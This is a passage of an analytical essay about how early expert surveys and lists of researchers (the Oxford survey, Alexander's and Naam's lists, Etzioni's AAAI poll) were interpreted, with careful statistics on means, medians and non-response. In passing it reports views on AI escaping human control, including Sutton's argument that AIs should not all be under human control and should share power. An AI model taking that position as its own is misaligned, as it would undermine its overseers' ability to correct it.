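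Müller and Bostrom noted the gap themselves and described it as a difference between "theoretical" and "technical" groups. Those labels don't fit very well, since nearly all of the AGI group did technical work. A clearer difference is that Müller and Bostrom recruited the PT-AI and AGI groups, unlike the others, through conferences on thinking machines. These two groups disagreed about how soon HLMI would come but gave almost the same probability of harm.

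The higher figures among conference attendees may come from self-selection, since people who already find the prospect of HLMI alarming may be more likely to attend such conferences. Or people who have spent time on the question may have noticed dangers that a specialist in computer vision, for example, has never had reason to consider. The survey results are consistent with both explanations. But the public dispute was about what leading AI researchers believed, so the relevant figures are the TOP100's, which were 21% for harm of either kind and 8% for catastrophe.

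The AGI group also expected more extreme outcomes than the TOP100. It put 52% of its probability on the two ends of the scale, against 28% for the TOP100, which gave "on balance good" by far the most probability. This difference would make sense if the AGI group was thinking of superintelligence and many of the TOP100 were thinking of a very useful technology with some drawbacks. Bostrom wrote that his own view was more polarised than the survey's results.

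Only 29 of the TOP100 replied. Müller and Bostrom followed up with people who hadn't replied, but they compared the latecomers' answers only on dates, so the follow-up doesn't help here. Even if all 71 others would have given harm no chance, the average across the hundred would still be about 6% for harm and 2% for catastrophe. Nobody would defend the assumption behind these very low estimates, and even a 2% chance of existential catastrophe would be a serious matter.

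### An average is not a head count

The overall figure of 18% for "extremely bad" is the average probability respondents gave that outcome, not the share of experts who expected a catastrophe. The survey's published tables don't show that share.

In two invented sets of 100 answers, the average chance given to catastrophe is 18%. In the first set, 20 people say 70% and the other 80 say 5%. In the second, 60 people say 20% and the other 40 say 15%. A fifth of the experts in the first set think catastrophe more likely than not, and the rest are mostly relaxed about it. In the second set, nobody thinks catastrophe likely, but everyone gives it at least a 15% chance.

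The average limits how many respondents could have given catastrophe a high probability. If a fraction *f* of them gave it a probability of at least *t*, their answers alone contribute at least *f* × *t* to the average, so *f* can't be more than the average divided by *t*. With an average of 18%, at most 36% of respondents could have given catastrophe a probability of 50% or more (0.18 / 0.5), and at most 18% could have been certain of it. For the TOP100, with an average of 8%, at most four of the 29 could have given it 50% or more. The share could also be zero in each case, because everybody might have answered close to the average.

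The true pattern was probably between the two invented ones. MIT Technology Review's *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* reported that more than half of the TOP100 respondents gave the two bad outcomes together at least a 15% chance, so concern about harm wasn't confined to a few of them. Their answers about catastrophe alone may have resembled those of machine-learning researchers who answered a nearly identical question in 2022. Those researchers gave "extremely bad" an average probability of 14%, but the median was 5% and only 9% of them gave it 50% or more, according to AI Impacts' *How bad a future do ML researchers expect?* (2023).

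That survey also shows why it matters that the Oxford figures on harm are means. Müller and Bostrom reported medians for the dates and for the step to superintelligence, but means for this question. They had a good reason to switch, since the means of the five options add up to 100% and the medians need not. But a few very high answers can inflate these means, as a few very late ones did for the dates, so the typical respondent may well have put the probability of catastrophe some way below 18%. The abstract gives a median in one sentence and "about one in three" two sentences later without mentioning the change.

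Müller and Bostrom also graphed the answers about dates, showing the share of respondents who had reached 10%, 50% and 90% confidence by each year. Readers on the forum LessWrong, discussing *Will superintelligent machines destroy humanity*, argued over whether a sentence about the survey's dates had confused probabilities with shares, and one of them checked the graph. The paper has no such graph for harm, but a journalist could have worked out the share from the raw answers on the survey's website.

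### How the press reported it

On 27 May 2015, Naked Security, a news site run by the security company Sophos, published *1 in 5 experts believe artificial intelligence will pose an ‘existential threat’* (2015). The headline mistakenly presented an average probability of 18% as a share of experts, and the first sentence repeated the error by calling the 18% a "significant minority of experts". That reading would be right only if 18% of the respondents had been certain of the threat and the other 82% had seen no chance of it.

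The headline also confuses a threat with a catastrophe. Someone who gives catastrophe a 10% chance could reasonably say that AI poses an existential threat, so far more than one in five respondents might have agreed that it does. The headline therefore didn't simply exaggerate the experts' concern. It implied that one group was worried and everyone else was unconcerned, when most of the sample may have given catastrophe some probability.

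Naked Security allowed for non-response by assuming that everyone who hadn't taken part would have chosen one of the good outcomes. It concluded that this "still leaves one in twenty prominent AI researchers" expecting an existential catastrophe. The arithmetic is roughly right, since 18% multiplied by the 31% response rate is 5.6%. The same worst-case method gives the TOP100's lower bounds. The 5.6% is a sensible minimum for the average probability across all 549 people invited, but like the 18%, it isn't a share of researchers.

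The article also dropped the condition that HLMI will exist, and said that just under one in three respondents expected a bad outcome and one in five an extremely bad one. The first figure (31%) already includes the second (18%), but a reader would naturally add them together and get about half.

Others exaggerated the claim as they repeated it. On the same day, That's Nonsense's *18% of experts claim AI will likely lead to end of humanity* cited Naked Security's report and attributed the 18% to "550 leading experts". That would be 99 people, but there were only 170 responses, of which at most about 31 could have expressed certainty. The article was also inconsistent about the claim's strength, with "likely" in its headline and "possibly" in its opening sentence.

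Wait But Why (2015), a popular blog, had got this right when it covered the same survey in January. The extracts in Toph's Notes show that it described participants as having assigned probabilities to the possible impacts, and that it called the result "the mean response".

Even people who know the subject well make this mistake. In the article that separated the Oxford groups, Astral Codex Ten also said that 5% of the experts in a 2016 survey predicted an extremely catastrophic outcome. The 5% was actually the probability that the median respondent gave to such an outcome. AI Impacts, which ran the survey, later warned against this reading, noting that it makes the result sound much less alarming than it is.

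### Why they expected harm

The four AI questions had no space for reasons, but respondents could leave a comment at the end. The survey's website collects these comments in PT-AI's *Questionnaire Experts Comments*. Respondents chose whether to take the survey and then whether to comment, so the comments can't show how common a view was, but they do show that respondents had very different things in mind when they answered the same questions.

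Several worried respondents had concerns other than machines escaping control. Bill Hibbard wrote that the main problem was that AI would "enable a small group of humans to dominate the rest", not the end of humanity. An anonymous respondent feared a society in which a few very rich owners of the technology left the majority with little. Tijn van der Zant, who works on robot brains, thought that HLMI descended from military systems would be much less likely to benefit humanity than HLMI descended from household robots. The machine-learning researcher Tom Dietterich did consider loss of control. He thought the chief danger was that HLMI might act in the world by manipulating people, but he thought this would require several systems with different owners to collude, and doubted it would happen.

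Among the unworried respondents, Stephen Muggleton attributed the current fear of AI largely to the sales of books and films, and the roboticist Wolfram Burgard said he had no fears. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, wrote that AI would be harder to manage and control than engineered biological systems, and that it was time for the field "to grow up".

David Davenport commented that superior machines would more likely than not replace humanity, provided it didn't wipe itself out first. He thought this was "probably a good thing" and compared it to the step from Neanderthals to modern humans. Most people would call that outcome an existential catastrophe, but a respondent with this view could rate it "extremely good" on the survey's scale. The averages would then count the expected end of humanity as a good outcome.

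Others objected to the question itself. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training by reward and punishment), complained that it assumed a single "impact on humanity", when people differ about what is good and bad. He also asked what the impact should be compared with. This is a fair point, because a respondent who expects nuclear war or climate disaster without HLMI might call a fairly grim future with it "on balance good". Tom Ziemke thought it odd to make people who didn't believe in HLMI assume it would exist, and expected this to make the answers hard to interpret. His objection is weaker, because without that assumption, a low probability of harm might only have meant that the respondent didn't expect HLMI.

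A respondent who entered 20% under the two bad outcomes might have been thinking of rogue superintelligence, robot armies or extreme inequality, or might just have had a general sense that powerful technologies go wrong. The form had no question about respondents' reasons, so anyone who cited the 31% as expert support for Bostrom's argument about loss of control was assuming what those reasons were.

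The answers count against the claim that people who work on AI saw no danger in it. AI Impacts' *FAQ* argues that although experts' guesses about the distant future may be poor forecasts, surveys of this kind can still refute the assumption that experts are confident all will be well. An average of 21% among some of the most cited people in the field is hard to reconcile with that assumption, even after allowing for who didn't reply. Bostrom drew a similarly limited conclusion in his book, where he said the surveys suggested at the very least that the topic was "worth a closer look".

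Müller and Bostrom wrote in the paper that the results "should be reason enough to do research" into the possible impact of superintelligence. That may be good advice, but it was their inference. The respondents hadn't endorsed it, and none of the form's questions was about what anyone should do. As AI Impacts' *AI hopes and fears in numbers* points out, someone can give an extremely bad outcome a high probability without supporting safety research, for instance because they think the situation is hopeless. Someone else might think a 5% chance of catastrophe justifies an enormous research effort.

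## Lists of worried and unworried researchers, 2015

Writers on both sides also tried to show what AI researchers believed by quoting some of them by name. Sofge's article in Popular Science was one of the more careful attempts. He wrote that he had chosen his interviewees for their work on machine learning, not for opinions they had already published, and that he had barely edited their replies. He interviewed Dileep George and Scott Phoenix, who founded the AI startup Vicarious; Yann LeCun, who directed AI research at Facebook; and Bengio.

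A shorter piece in Popular Science's March issue, *Why Artificial Intelligence Will Not Obliterate Humanity*, quoted or paraphrased three of the same four people. According to the article, few people who worked in AI were particularly worried about runaway superintelligence. Bengio said people in his field worried instead about fear-mongering, partly because someone who believed the claims of extreme danger might target researchers.

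Andrew Ng, chief scientist of the Chinese search company Baidu, said in an interview in Splinter's *The case against killer robots* that he saw no way for the software he and his colleagues wrote to "turn evil". He said he didn't work on preventing this for the same reason he didn't work on overpopulation on Mars. Overpopulation there might be a serious problem in hundreds of years, but nobody could usefully work on it yet. He was more concerned that machines would displace workers.

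In May 2015 the technologist and novelist Ramez Naam put four researchers together in Marginal Revolution's *What Do AI Researchers Think of the Risks of AI?*. Naam pointed out that Musk, Hawking and Gates weren't AI researchers, and then quoted people who were:

- Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle, said the dystopian vision "equates intelligence with autonomy" by assuming that a smart computer would create its own goals.
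- Littman said that computers wouldn't suddenly wake up and turn on people, but that trading algorithms and power grids could go badly wrong.
- LeCun said that most of the people asking what would stop a superintelligent machine from removing its own safeguards weren't AI researchers.
- Ng said that most people he talked to didn't think the field was on the path to sentience or consciousness.

Naam added an argument about incentives, which was that nobody would want a self-driving car that had opinions and might ask for a raise.

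These quotations do little to answer the question in Naam's title. LeCun talks about who was asking, without answering their question. Ng talks about consciousness, which a machine might not need to be dangerous. Littman rejects a scenario that Muehlhauser also rejected. Only Etzioni disputes the danger, and none of the four, as quoted, denies that superintelligence is possible or says how far away it is.

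### Alexander's counter-list

Scott Alexander replied the same month with *AI Researchers On AI Risk*, a post on his blog, Slate Star Codex. He complained that articles like Naam's kept quoting the same few people and never mentioned that other researchers disagreed. His own list had ten living researchers, plus Alan Turing and I. J. Good.

Alexander said he included only the most prestigious researchers, meaning full professors at good universities with many highly cited papers, or very well respected scientists at big companies. They had to work in AI and machine learning and to have made "multiple strong statements" in support of a near-term singularity "and/or" extreme risk from superintelligent AI. The singularity is a loose term for the point at which machines surpass people and change the world beyond recognition. Because of the "and/or", someone who expected superhuman machines soon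 but did not fear them could qualify for a list about AI risk.

All ten treated human-level or superhuman machines as possible. The table shows how far Alexander's quotations and descriptions support the other three claims in the dispute.

| Researcher | Is it near? | Is it dangerous? | Should work start now? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stuart Russell | No date | Yes | Yes |
| David McAllester | Possibly within a couple of decades | Yes | It seems "prudent" to consider the issue |
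| Hans Moravec | Human level by 2040 | No, he welcomes it | Nothing on this |
| Shane Legg | Human level by the mid-2020s | Yes | Yes |
| Steve Omohundro | Perhaps "soon" | Yes | Yes |
| Murray Shanahan | No date | Both a threat and an opportunity | People should imagine both outcomes |
| Marcus Hutter | Possibly this century | Some "drastic consequences" | Nothing on this |
| Jürgen Schmidhuber | Within a few decades | Russell's concerns "seem reasonable" | Nothing on this |
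| Richard Sutton | Significant chance within his listeners' lifetimes | Yes, if people enslave AIs | Yes |
| Andrew Davison | Perhaps 20 to 30 years | No firm opinion | People should talk about it |

Only four of the ten (Russell, McAllester, Legg and Omohundro) plainly warn of danger, though McAllester expected the early stages of general AI to be safe. The views of the other six range from qualified concern to enthusiasm.

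Russell easily meets the criteria. He was a professor at Berkeley and co-wrote the standard AI textbook. He argued that AI would probably succeed and that unconstrained success would bring huge risks and huge benefits, so people should ask now how to improve the odds. His argument supports three of the four claims, but not the claim that superintelligence is near. Russell objected to people who were sure it was centuries away. He recalled that less than 24 hours separated the physicist Ernest Rutherford's confident dismissal of atomic energy from Leo Szilard's invention of the nuclear chain reaction. But the story is only a reason not to be certain, and Russell later answered "more than 25 years" in Etzioni's poll, as he and Dafoe disclosed in MIT Technology Review.

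Moravec is a much weaker entry. He was a distinguished roboticist, but Alexander's only evidence for his views is an Amazon description of one of his books. According to the description, Moravec expected machines to surpass people by 2050 and embraced them as humanity's "evolutionary heirs". Someone who thinks the end of human control would be a catastrophe could cite him as predicting it, but not as a researcher who was worried about it.

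Hutter, a professor at the Australian National University, mostly made predictions. Alexander quoted from the conclusions of Hutter's *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012), which says that a technological explosion "may" occur this century and would probably take the form of a society of intelligent agents in a simulated world. Hutter did expect the value of an individual life to drop suddenly, with drastic consequences, but this falls short of a warning of extinction. Alexander also left out Hutter's admission that the predictions were speculative.

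Sutton's entry is the most misleading, although nearly all the words are his, taken from a talk at a conference held by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks from technology. Alexander quoted him as saying that AIs "will not be under our control", but the slide says they "will not *all* be under our control". The slides, titled *Creating Human-level AI*, gave human-level AI a 25% chance of arriving by 2030, a 50% chance by 2040 and a 10% chance of never arriving.

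The omitted context matters more than the missing word. Sutton was warning people who wanted to keep AIs under control that superintelligent slaves would become superintelligent adversaries, and he complained that "many here are trying to make slavery work". He recommended sharing power with the machines, and told his listeners to lose their sense of entitlement and include AIs in their "circle of empathy". He did think society should prepare, but much of the worried camp would have seen the preparations he recommended as part of the danger.

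Davison, who works on robot vision at Imperial College London, wrote on his website that superhuman AI might come within 20 to 30 years. He said he would mostly avoid saying whether this was good or bad, though he was "definitely not in the super-optimistic camp". His quotation mainly supports the claim that superintelligence is near.

Turing and Good are on the list for their stature. Turing expected machines to take control "at some stage", and Good made his argument about an intelligence explosion in the 1960s. Their views show that the idea had a respectable history in computer science, but not what anybody in the field thought in 2015.

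### Did the sceptics and the worriers agree?

Alexander worried that his list would make the field look split between "believers" and "skeptics". He had noticed that skeptics kept arguing that human-level AI was nowhere near and that banning AI research would be idiotic. He agreed with both points and said that the leaders of the worried camp did too. He thought both sides believed that a few bright people should start preliminary work and that nobody should panic.

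He supported the first point partly with the Oxford survey. He wrote that, on average, "75% believe" superintelligence will follow within thirty years of human-level AI, but 75% was the median probability that respondents gave, not the share of respondents who believed this.

Some sceptics did say what Alexander attributed to them. LeCun said that people needed to think about an AI uprising and design precautions even if it was very unlikely and very far off, though they had plenty of time. Horvitz told an interviewer that the stakes were high enough to justify some effort even if the chance was small. Bart Selman, a computer scientist at Cornell, came closest, saying in Popular Science's *An Open Letter To Everyone Tricked Into Fearing Artificial Intelligence* (2015) that studying runaway superintelligence was a job for "a few people".

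Ng doesn't fit this description, because he thought the work would be unproductive, which is a reason for nobody to do it yet. Viktoriya Krakovna, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, went further than Alexander when she summarised his article in *What AI Researchers Say About Risks from AI* (2015). She concluded that AI researchers agreed that "research into potential risks is good". Ng didn't agree, at least about research on superintelligence in 2015.

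Several sceptics also disputed the facts. In *'Rise of the Machines' is Not a Likely Future*, Littman accepted that computers were improving quickly but said that an intelligence explosion "demonstrably violates" what is known about computer science. He gave three main reasons. Building faster computers takes factories and materials as well as ingenuity, and it gets more expensive. Physics limits how fast a transistor can switch. Many problems associated with intelligence are NP-complete, a class of problems for which nobody has found a fast general method. People get by with simplified mental models, which are quick but inaccurate.

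This is a real argument against unlimited growth in intelligence, but a weak one against superintelligence. People don't solve hard problems perfectly, so a machine would only need better shortcuts than theirs to outthink them. Littman also traced the idea of an intelligence explosion to Moore's law, the long-running exponential growth in computing power, whereas Good's argument depended on machines getting better at designing machines. Littman's case was about whether an explosion could happen, not when to prepare for it. He also objected to "dramatically changing" the research agenda to focus on safety.

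Etzioni mainly objected to the idea that an AI would pursue its own purposes, so his main objection wasn't about timing either. Extracts in the University of Washington's *It's Time to Intelligently Discuss Artificial Intelligence* (2014) show that he compared such an AI to a calculator making its own calculations. He did add that software couldn't yet pass a fourth-grade science test, and that unjustified fear could lead to deaths by holding back useful research. Alexander replied that anyone who had read Bostrom would know that the goals were the problem. Bostrom worried that a machine could be dangerous if people specified its purpose badly, even if it never invented a purpose of its own.

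LeCun had sounded agreeable when Alexander quoted him, but he was more dismissive in a partly joking Facebook post in February 2016. He called an AI apocalypse "extremely unlikely" and said it would take many stupid engineering mistakes and an AI designed to be malevolent. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Reply to LeCun on AI safety*, agreed that any such risk was probably decades away, but said he knew of nobody worried about malevolence.

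Muehlhauser quoted Russell's explanation of what worried people. If a system optimises many variables but its objective depends on only some of them, it will often push the others to extreme values. Suppose a manager tells a machine to minimise a factory's costs but forgets to mention pollution. If the dirtiest fuel is slightly cheaper, the machine will choose it, however much harm the smoke does. LeCun thought a catastrophe would require ridiculously bad design, while Russell thought an ordinary omission could be enough if the machine was sufficiently capable, a disagreement that doesn't depend on when such a machine is built.

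*Replies to people who argue against worrying about long-term AI safety risks* (Muehlhauser 2015) indexes such exchanges and labels each by topic. Six of the nine replies are labelled as being about timelines, but all six also have another label, such as malevolence or the intelligence explosion. Muehlhauser chose the labels as an opponent of the people being answered, and he added at least one of the replies later. Still, the labels suggest that Alexander was right about how often timing came up but wrong to treat it as most of the dispute.

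His account of what many less vocal researchers believed was better supported. In a 2016 survey of machine-learning researchers, 70% thought Russell's argument pointed to at least a moderately important problem, but 63% thought working on it now was less valuable than working on other problems in the field, as Slate Star Codex reported in 2017.

### What a list can establish

Sofge claimed that "genuine A.I. researchers" weren't worried. Taken literally, this means all of them, so Russell alone is enough to refute it. Alexander's list refuted the claim well, despite its weaker entries, because nobody could plausibly say that Russell or Legg, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, didn't know the field.

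*An Open Letter To Everyone Tricked Into Fearing Artificial Intelligence* conceded that some AI researchers were extremely concerned about superintelligence, but said they were in "the extreme minority". Lists of ten worried researchers and four unworried ones can't settle whether that was true, because a list can't show how common a view is.

The worst-case bounds for a survey apply to lists too. Suppose that 500 researchers were eminent enough to qualify for either list. If all ten on Alexander's list were worried and all four on Naam's were not, the worried share could be anything from 2% (10 out of 500) to 99.2% (496 out of 500). Calculating these bounds requires the total number of eligible researchers, which neither Naam nor Alexander gave.

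Katja Grace, publishing results from the 2016 survey for AI Impacts in June 2017, said that a good collection of quotations could show that worry about AI was "no longer a fringe view". But she had found it hard to see how opinion was distributed without knowing how many names there were in total, how well known they were, and what "publication biases" affected which of them people heard from.

Those biases could be large. Researchers who write books about the singularity or tell reporters it's nonsense are easy to find, but someone who is mildly concerned and busy with other work may never say anything quotable. The compilers weren't neutral either. Alexander thanked people from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and the Future of Life Institute for their help, and both organisations wanted more work on AI risk. On the other side, LeCun appeared in both Popular Science articles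 and in Naam's post, so someone who read all three might have thought that more researchers had spoken than had.

One of Alexander's readers objected on different grounds, arguing that people optimistic about AI are more likely to enter the field, just as people who hope to find life on Mars may be drawn to astrophysics. On this view, even a complete count of AI researchers would overstate the case for superintelligence. Alexander answered that critics couldn't dismiss AI researchers as biased and everyone else as ignorant, because that would leave nobody to trust. Another reader replied that both groups might be unreliable for different reasons. That is logically possible, but it would undermine Naam's list as much as Alexander's.

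### The open letter

The longest list of 2015 was an open letter from the Future of Life Institute. It followed a private conference of about 70 researchers in Puerto Rico in early January. *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), a notice dated 11 January from CSER, a Cambridge research centre on existential risk, reports over 70 early signatories. By the time AI Magazine printed the letter as *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), nearly 7,000 people had signed, including filmmakers, students and many senior AI researchers.

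The text recommends more research on making AI "robust and beneficial" and on avoiding "potential pitfalls", and says that AI systems "must do what we want them to do". It doesn't mention superintelligence or extinction, although a companion document discusses fears about superintelligence. Someone who cared only about safe self-driving cars could sign it without reservation.

Many sceptics signed, including Etzioni, whose name is among the earliest, near those of LeCun, Bengio and Horvitz and on the same list as Musk, Hawking and Bostrom. All four researchers Sofge interviewed had signed, as had at least five of Alexander's ten (Russell, Legg, Omohundro, Shanahan and Davison). Ng and Littman aren't among the early names but could be among the thousands who signed later.

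Etzioni's signature was consistent with his article, since he could favour research on reliable AI and still think the fear of superintelligence was confused. A commenter in the forum thread *Etzioni* pointed out that he had co-written a widely read paper on long-term AI safety as early as 1994, though it wasn't about superintelligence. Because both Etzioni and Bostrom signed, the signatories can't all be counted as worried about superintelligence, or all as unworried.

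Some reporters misread the letter immediately. Littman cited the headline "Artificial Intelligence Experts Pledge to Protect Humanity from Machines", and explained that many of his colleagues had signed simply to support avoiding the technology's pitfalls. Selman, who had contributed to the letter, said that superintelligence was "not that big of a worry for us". Popular Science made the opposite mistake by presenting the organisers as in no particular hurry about superintelligence. After Musk gave the institute $10 million to distribute for research on keeping AI beneficial, the magazine added an update admitting that it had underplayed the institute's interest in acting on superintelligence.

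### How the lists have aged

Some of the evidence researchers gave in 2014 and 2015 looks very different in late 2026. Etzioni's point that software couldn't pass a fourth-grade science test is long out of date. Sutton's slides extended a trend in computer Go to project a machine world champion in 2025, but the program AlphaGo beat human champions well before then. Legg predicted that AI would pass human level in the mid-2020s, "though many people won't accept that this has happened". Most forecasters still put that milestone in the future, but the more bullish ones expect something close to it soon, so he may not have been far off.

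Sutton's views on control seem to have changed little. In the abstract of a more recent talk, *The future of AI*, he called AI the "inevitable next big step in the development of the universe" and said that people should embrace it with courage and pride. He opposed centralised control based on fear or safety. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *What is the future of AI alignment?* describes a discussion he took part in about whether AI should always follow human values, and about a future in which people and machines might live as equals. Alexander was right that Sutton took superintelligence seriously, but a reader would have been badly wrong to think Sutton was an ally of the safety movement.

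Bengio has become much more worried since 2015, when the press regularly cited him as an unworried expert and he warned against fear-mongering. He has written at length, in *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, about how "rogue AIs" could cause catastrophes for humanity. One possibility he asks readers to consider is that people will know within ten years how to build a superhuman AI at a price a midsize company could afford, and that someone will then give it instructions that make it autonomous and dangerously misaligned. Geoffrey Hinton, another early signatory of the open letter, has also become much more worried.

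## The 2016 poll of AAAI fellows

In February 2016 Bostrom spoke at the annual conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) in Phoenix. Conitzer, who was there, wrote that no speaker in recent memory had been as controversial. Some people complained on social media that the forum gave Bostrom credibility he didn't deserve. Others urged people to keep an open mind, but Conitzer didn't see any of them endorse Bostrom's ideas. He assumed that most AI researchers shrugged and went back to work.

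A panel on unemployment caused by AI followed Bostrom's talk. Etzioni drew supportive laughs when he pointed out that Bostrom had presented no data, though he quickly acknowledged that this was inherent in the problem. Tom Dietterich, the president of AAAI, doubted that the kind of intelligence explosion Bostrom described would happen and wanted to know what experiments could test the idea. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, said it was as if people had responded to the discovery of the structure of DNA by thinking only about how to abuse it. Conitzer thought this was an excellent point, but added that there were surely also risks that nobody had noticed yet.

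He attributed the cool reception partly to the culture of the profession. AI researchers had lost funding more than once after making careless promises and had fought hard for scientific respect, so they avoided anything that looked like unsubstantiated hype. They earned that respect with technical results, such as a better algorithm for an established problem, and rarely discussed philosophy after the introductory lecture. They were also sensitive about money. Funding was already tight, and during the conference someone at another scientific meeting called for 10% of the AI research budget to go to studying AI's effects on society.

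Conitzer also gave reasons that had more to do with the technology. Researchers felt that quite a few components of a superintelligent machine were still missing. They had watched computers beat chess champions with techniques that were of little use for anything else, and had learned to conclude after each success that the hard problems lay elsewhere. They were also wary of long forecasts. More time remained until the end of the century than had passed since Alan Turing's 1936 paper laid the foundations of computer science.

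Researchers might say superintelligence will come late because they think AI still lacks necessary components, or because they dislike hype and want to avoid saying that it might come early. It would be hard to tell from a poll of these researchers whether an answer was a considered forecast or professional caution.

### One question, four answers

In March 2016, AAAI sent an anonymous survey to 193 of its fellows on Etzioni's behalf, according to AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey*. AAAI makes people fellows for significant and sustained contributions to AI, usually over at least ten years. Etzioni had been a fellow since 2003.

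The survey gave Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, naming him and his book, and then asked a single question, "When do you think we will achieve Superintelligence?" Bostrom's definition is far more demanding than the Oxford survey's definition of HLMI.

Eighty fellows replied, a response rate of 41%. The last column of the table gives the worst-case bounds for all 193 fellows.

| Answer | Replies | Share of replies | Possible share of all 193 |
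|---|---|---|---|
| In the next 10 years | 0 | 0% | 0% to 59% |
| In the next 10–25 years | 6 | 7.5% | 3% to 62% |
| In more than 25 years | 54 | 67.5% | 28% to 87% |
| Never | 20 | 25% | 10% to 69% |

The respondents were eminent, and Walsh (2017) named four of them in *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment*: Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning; Ed Feigenbaum, who helped found the study of expert systems; the roboticist Rodney Brooks; and Peter Norvig, Russell's co-author on the standard AI textbook. The survey was anonymous, so these four had presumably chosen to identify themselves.

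Mentioning Bostrom in the question may have affected the answers. A month earlier, he had annoyed much of this community at its own conference. Some fellows may have answered according to their opinion of him, and others may have deleted the question because of it. Every fellow received the same wording, so there is no way to tell whether the mention had an effect or how large it was.

### Etzioni's article

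Etzioni published the results in MIT Technology Review on 20 September 2016 under the headline "No, the Experts Don't Think Superintelligent AI is a Threat to Humanity". According to the subtitle, most of the people who should really know didn't believe in such a threat. The political scientist Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell quoted it, along with the main steps of Etzioni's argument, in their reply in the same magazine.

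Etzioni complained that Bostrom's main source of data on the arrival of human-level intelligence was a set of opinion surveys. He then offered his own survey of a more distinguished group, in which 92.5% of respondents answered "more than 25 years" or "never". He described anything more than 25 years away as "beyond the foreseeable horizon". He concluded that predictions of superintelligence within that horizon "are not supported by the available data", words that Nature World News' *Artificial Intelligence* (2016) quoted.

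Etzioni also argued that gloomy predictions often ignore what AI could do to prevent medical errors and car accidents. He told Carmichael (2016), in *The Beginner's Guide to the A.I. Apocalypse, 2016 Edition*, that he hoped future programs would understand the research literature well enough to warn doctors about dangerous drug combinations. These potential benefits are a good reason not to frighten people away from AI research, but they have no bearing on how likely a catastrophe is or what the fellows thought about one.

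Etzioni supported his interpretation with comments from the fellows, three of which appear in BioEdge's *What the experts think of malign superintelligence*. One fellow wrote, "Way, way, way more than 25 years. Centuries most likely. But not never." Another said that AI researchers were competing with millions of years of evolution, and that programs that excelled at a single task were poorly suited to a world that isn't neatly divided into single problems. The third called Bostrom a "professional scare monger" and compared him to Donald Trump. Etzioni later apologised for printing that comment.

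The "centuries" comment fits Etzioni's conclusion well, and Carmichael reported that many respondents would have chosen "several centuries from now" if they could have. But Etzioni selected these comments, and his count of the others is not on record. Russell also answered "more than 25 years", but he thought the danger serious enough to start work on immediately.

BioEdge soon attributed Etzioni's wording to the fellows themselves, reporting that 92% of them "thought that it was beyond the foreseeable horizon". That phrase did not appear among the four answers. A blogger called RedQ went further in *Bostrom S.A.I.?*, writing that most scientists in the area thought superintelligence was fiction and that the consensus was "probably impossible", although three quarters of the respondents expected it to happen eventually. One of RedQ's readers objected that there was "a vast space between 25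 years and never" and that even 26 years seemed very near for something so disruptive.

The article has had at least three headlines. RedQ cited it as "Are the Experts Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence?", and when AI Impacts looked it up in November 2019, the headline was "Most Experts Say AI Isn't as Much of a Threat as You Might Think". These later versions are milder than the original's "No", but all three are about danger, even though the poll question was about dates.

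### The case for asking the fellows

Etzioni had a good case on the narrower question of timing. The pooled Oxford figures drew heavily on people who had attended conferences on artificial general intelligence, and only 29 of the 170 responses came from the most cited authors. Anyone who wanted to know senior AI researchers' views had reason to look for a better sample.

The Australian AI researcher Toby Walsh had the same suspicion about the Oxford survey and tested it more directly in early 2017. He used Müller and Bostrom's definition of HLMI and the same three probabilities, but surveyed 200 authors from two leading AI conferences and 101 robotics experts. The median AI author gave HLMI a 10% chance by 2035, a 50% chance by 2061 and a 90% chance by 2109. The 50% date is 21 years later than the Oxford survey's overall median and 11 years later than the median for its TOP100 group. The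 robotics experts were about as cautious as the AI authors.

Walsh also surveyed 548 readers of a news article about a poker-playing program, most of whom were presumably not AI experts. They put even odds at 2039, almost the same as the Oxford sample's 2040, which weakens the case for quoting 2040 as the judgement of experts. Walsh's respondents had to choose from a short list of years, so differences of a few years may come from the format, but a gap of two decades probably doesn't.

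The fellows were a reasonable group to ask. They had long been active in the field, and compared with the TOP100 group, nearly three times as many replied, at a higher rate (41% against 29%). They were arguably the best sample available in 2016 for estimating when senior researchers expected superintelligence.

Non-response is also less of a problem here than the worst-case bounds suggest. The poll didn't prove that most fellows expected superintelligence to take more than 25 years or never to come, because the 74 who gave one of those answers are only 38% of the 193. But for a majority of the fellows to expect it within 25 years, at least 91 of the 113 who didn't reply would have to have thought so. That is about 80%, compared with 7.5% of those who replied. Such a large difference between the two groups is very unlikely, so Etzioni was almost certainly right that most fellows didn't expect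 superintelligence by 2041.

He was also less dismissive in conversation than in his headline. He told Carmichael that malevolent AI was "a reasonable thing to think about" over 50 or 100 years or more, and objected mainly to treating it as urgent. As one reason, he cited a contest his institute had run, in which thousands of teams tried to write a program that could pass an eighth-grade science test. None scored above 60%, even though the contest used only the multiple-choice questions. He thought a program such as AlphaGo, which had beaten the Go champion Lee Sedol in the same month as the poll, was still a narrow system engineered by people for one task.

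Senior researchers can still misjudge where their field is heading. Conitzer pointed out that most AI and machine-learning researchers had dismissed the work behind deep learning, which AlphaGo relied on, until a few stubborn people got impressive results from it. If most researchers could misjudge a technique that already existed, their views about 2041 deserve only modest weight.

### What the answers leave out

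The poll had no question about harm. A fellow who expected superintelligence in 2060 would have chosen "more than 25 years" whether they thought it would cure every disease or probably kill everybody. The 20 who answered "never" might still have feared other kinds of AI. The poll therefore supports neither the original headline nor its opposite.

The fellows also did not give probabilities. Walsh called the question, "When do you think we will achieve Superintelligence?", "rather ambiguous" and thought it very difficult to draw many conclusions from the answers. The most natural answer is a best guess, so someone who saw a 40% chance of superintelligence by 2041 and a 60% chance of a later date would choose "more than 25 years".

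The published results are consistent with very different average estimates of the chance that superintelligence would arrive within 25 years. Suppose the six fellows who chose 10 to 25 years each gave it a 60% chance, and the 20 who chose "never" gave it no chance. If the other 54 each gave it 1%, the average across all 80 would be about 5%. If those 54 each gave it 40%, the average would be 31.5%. A government might reasonably plan quite differently for a 5% chance than for one of nearly a third.

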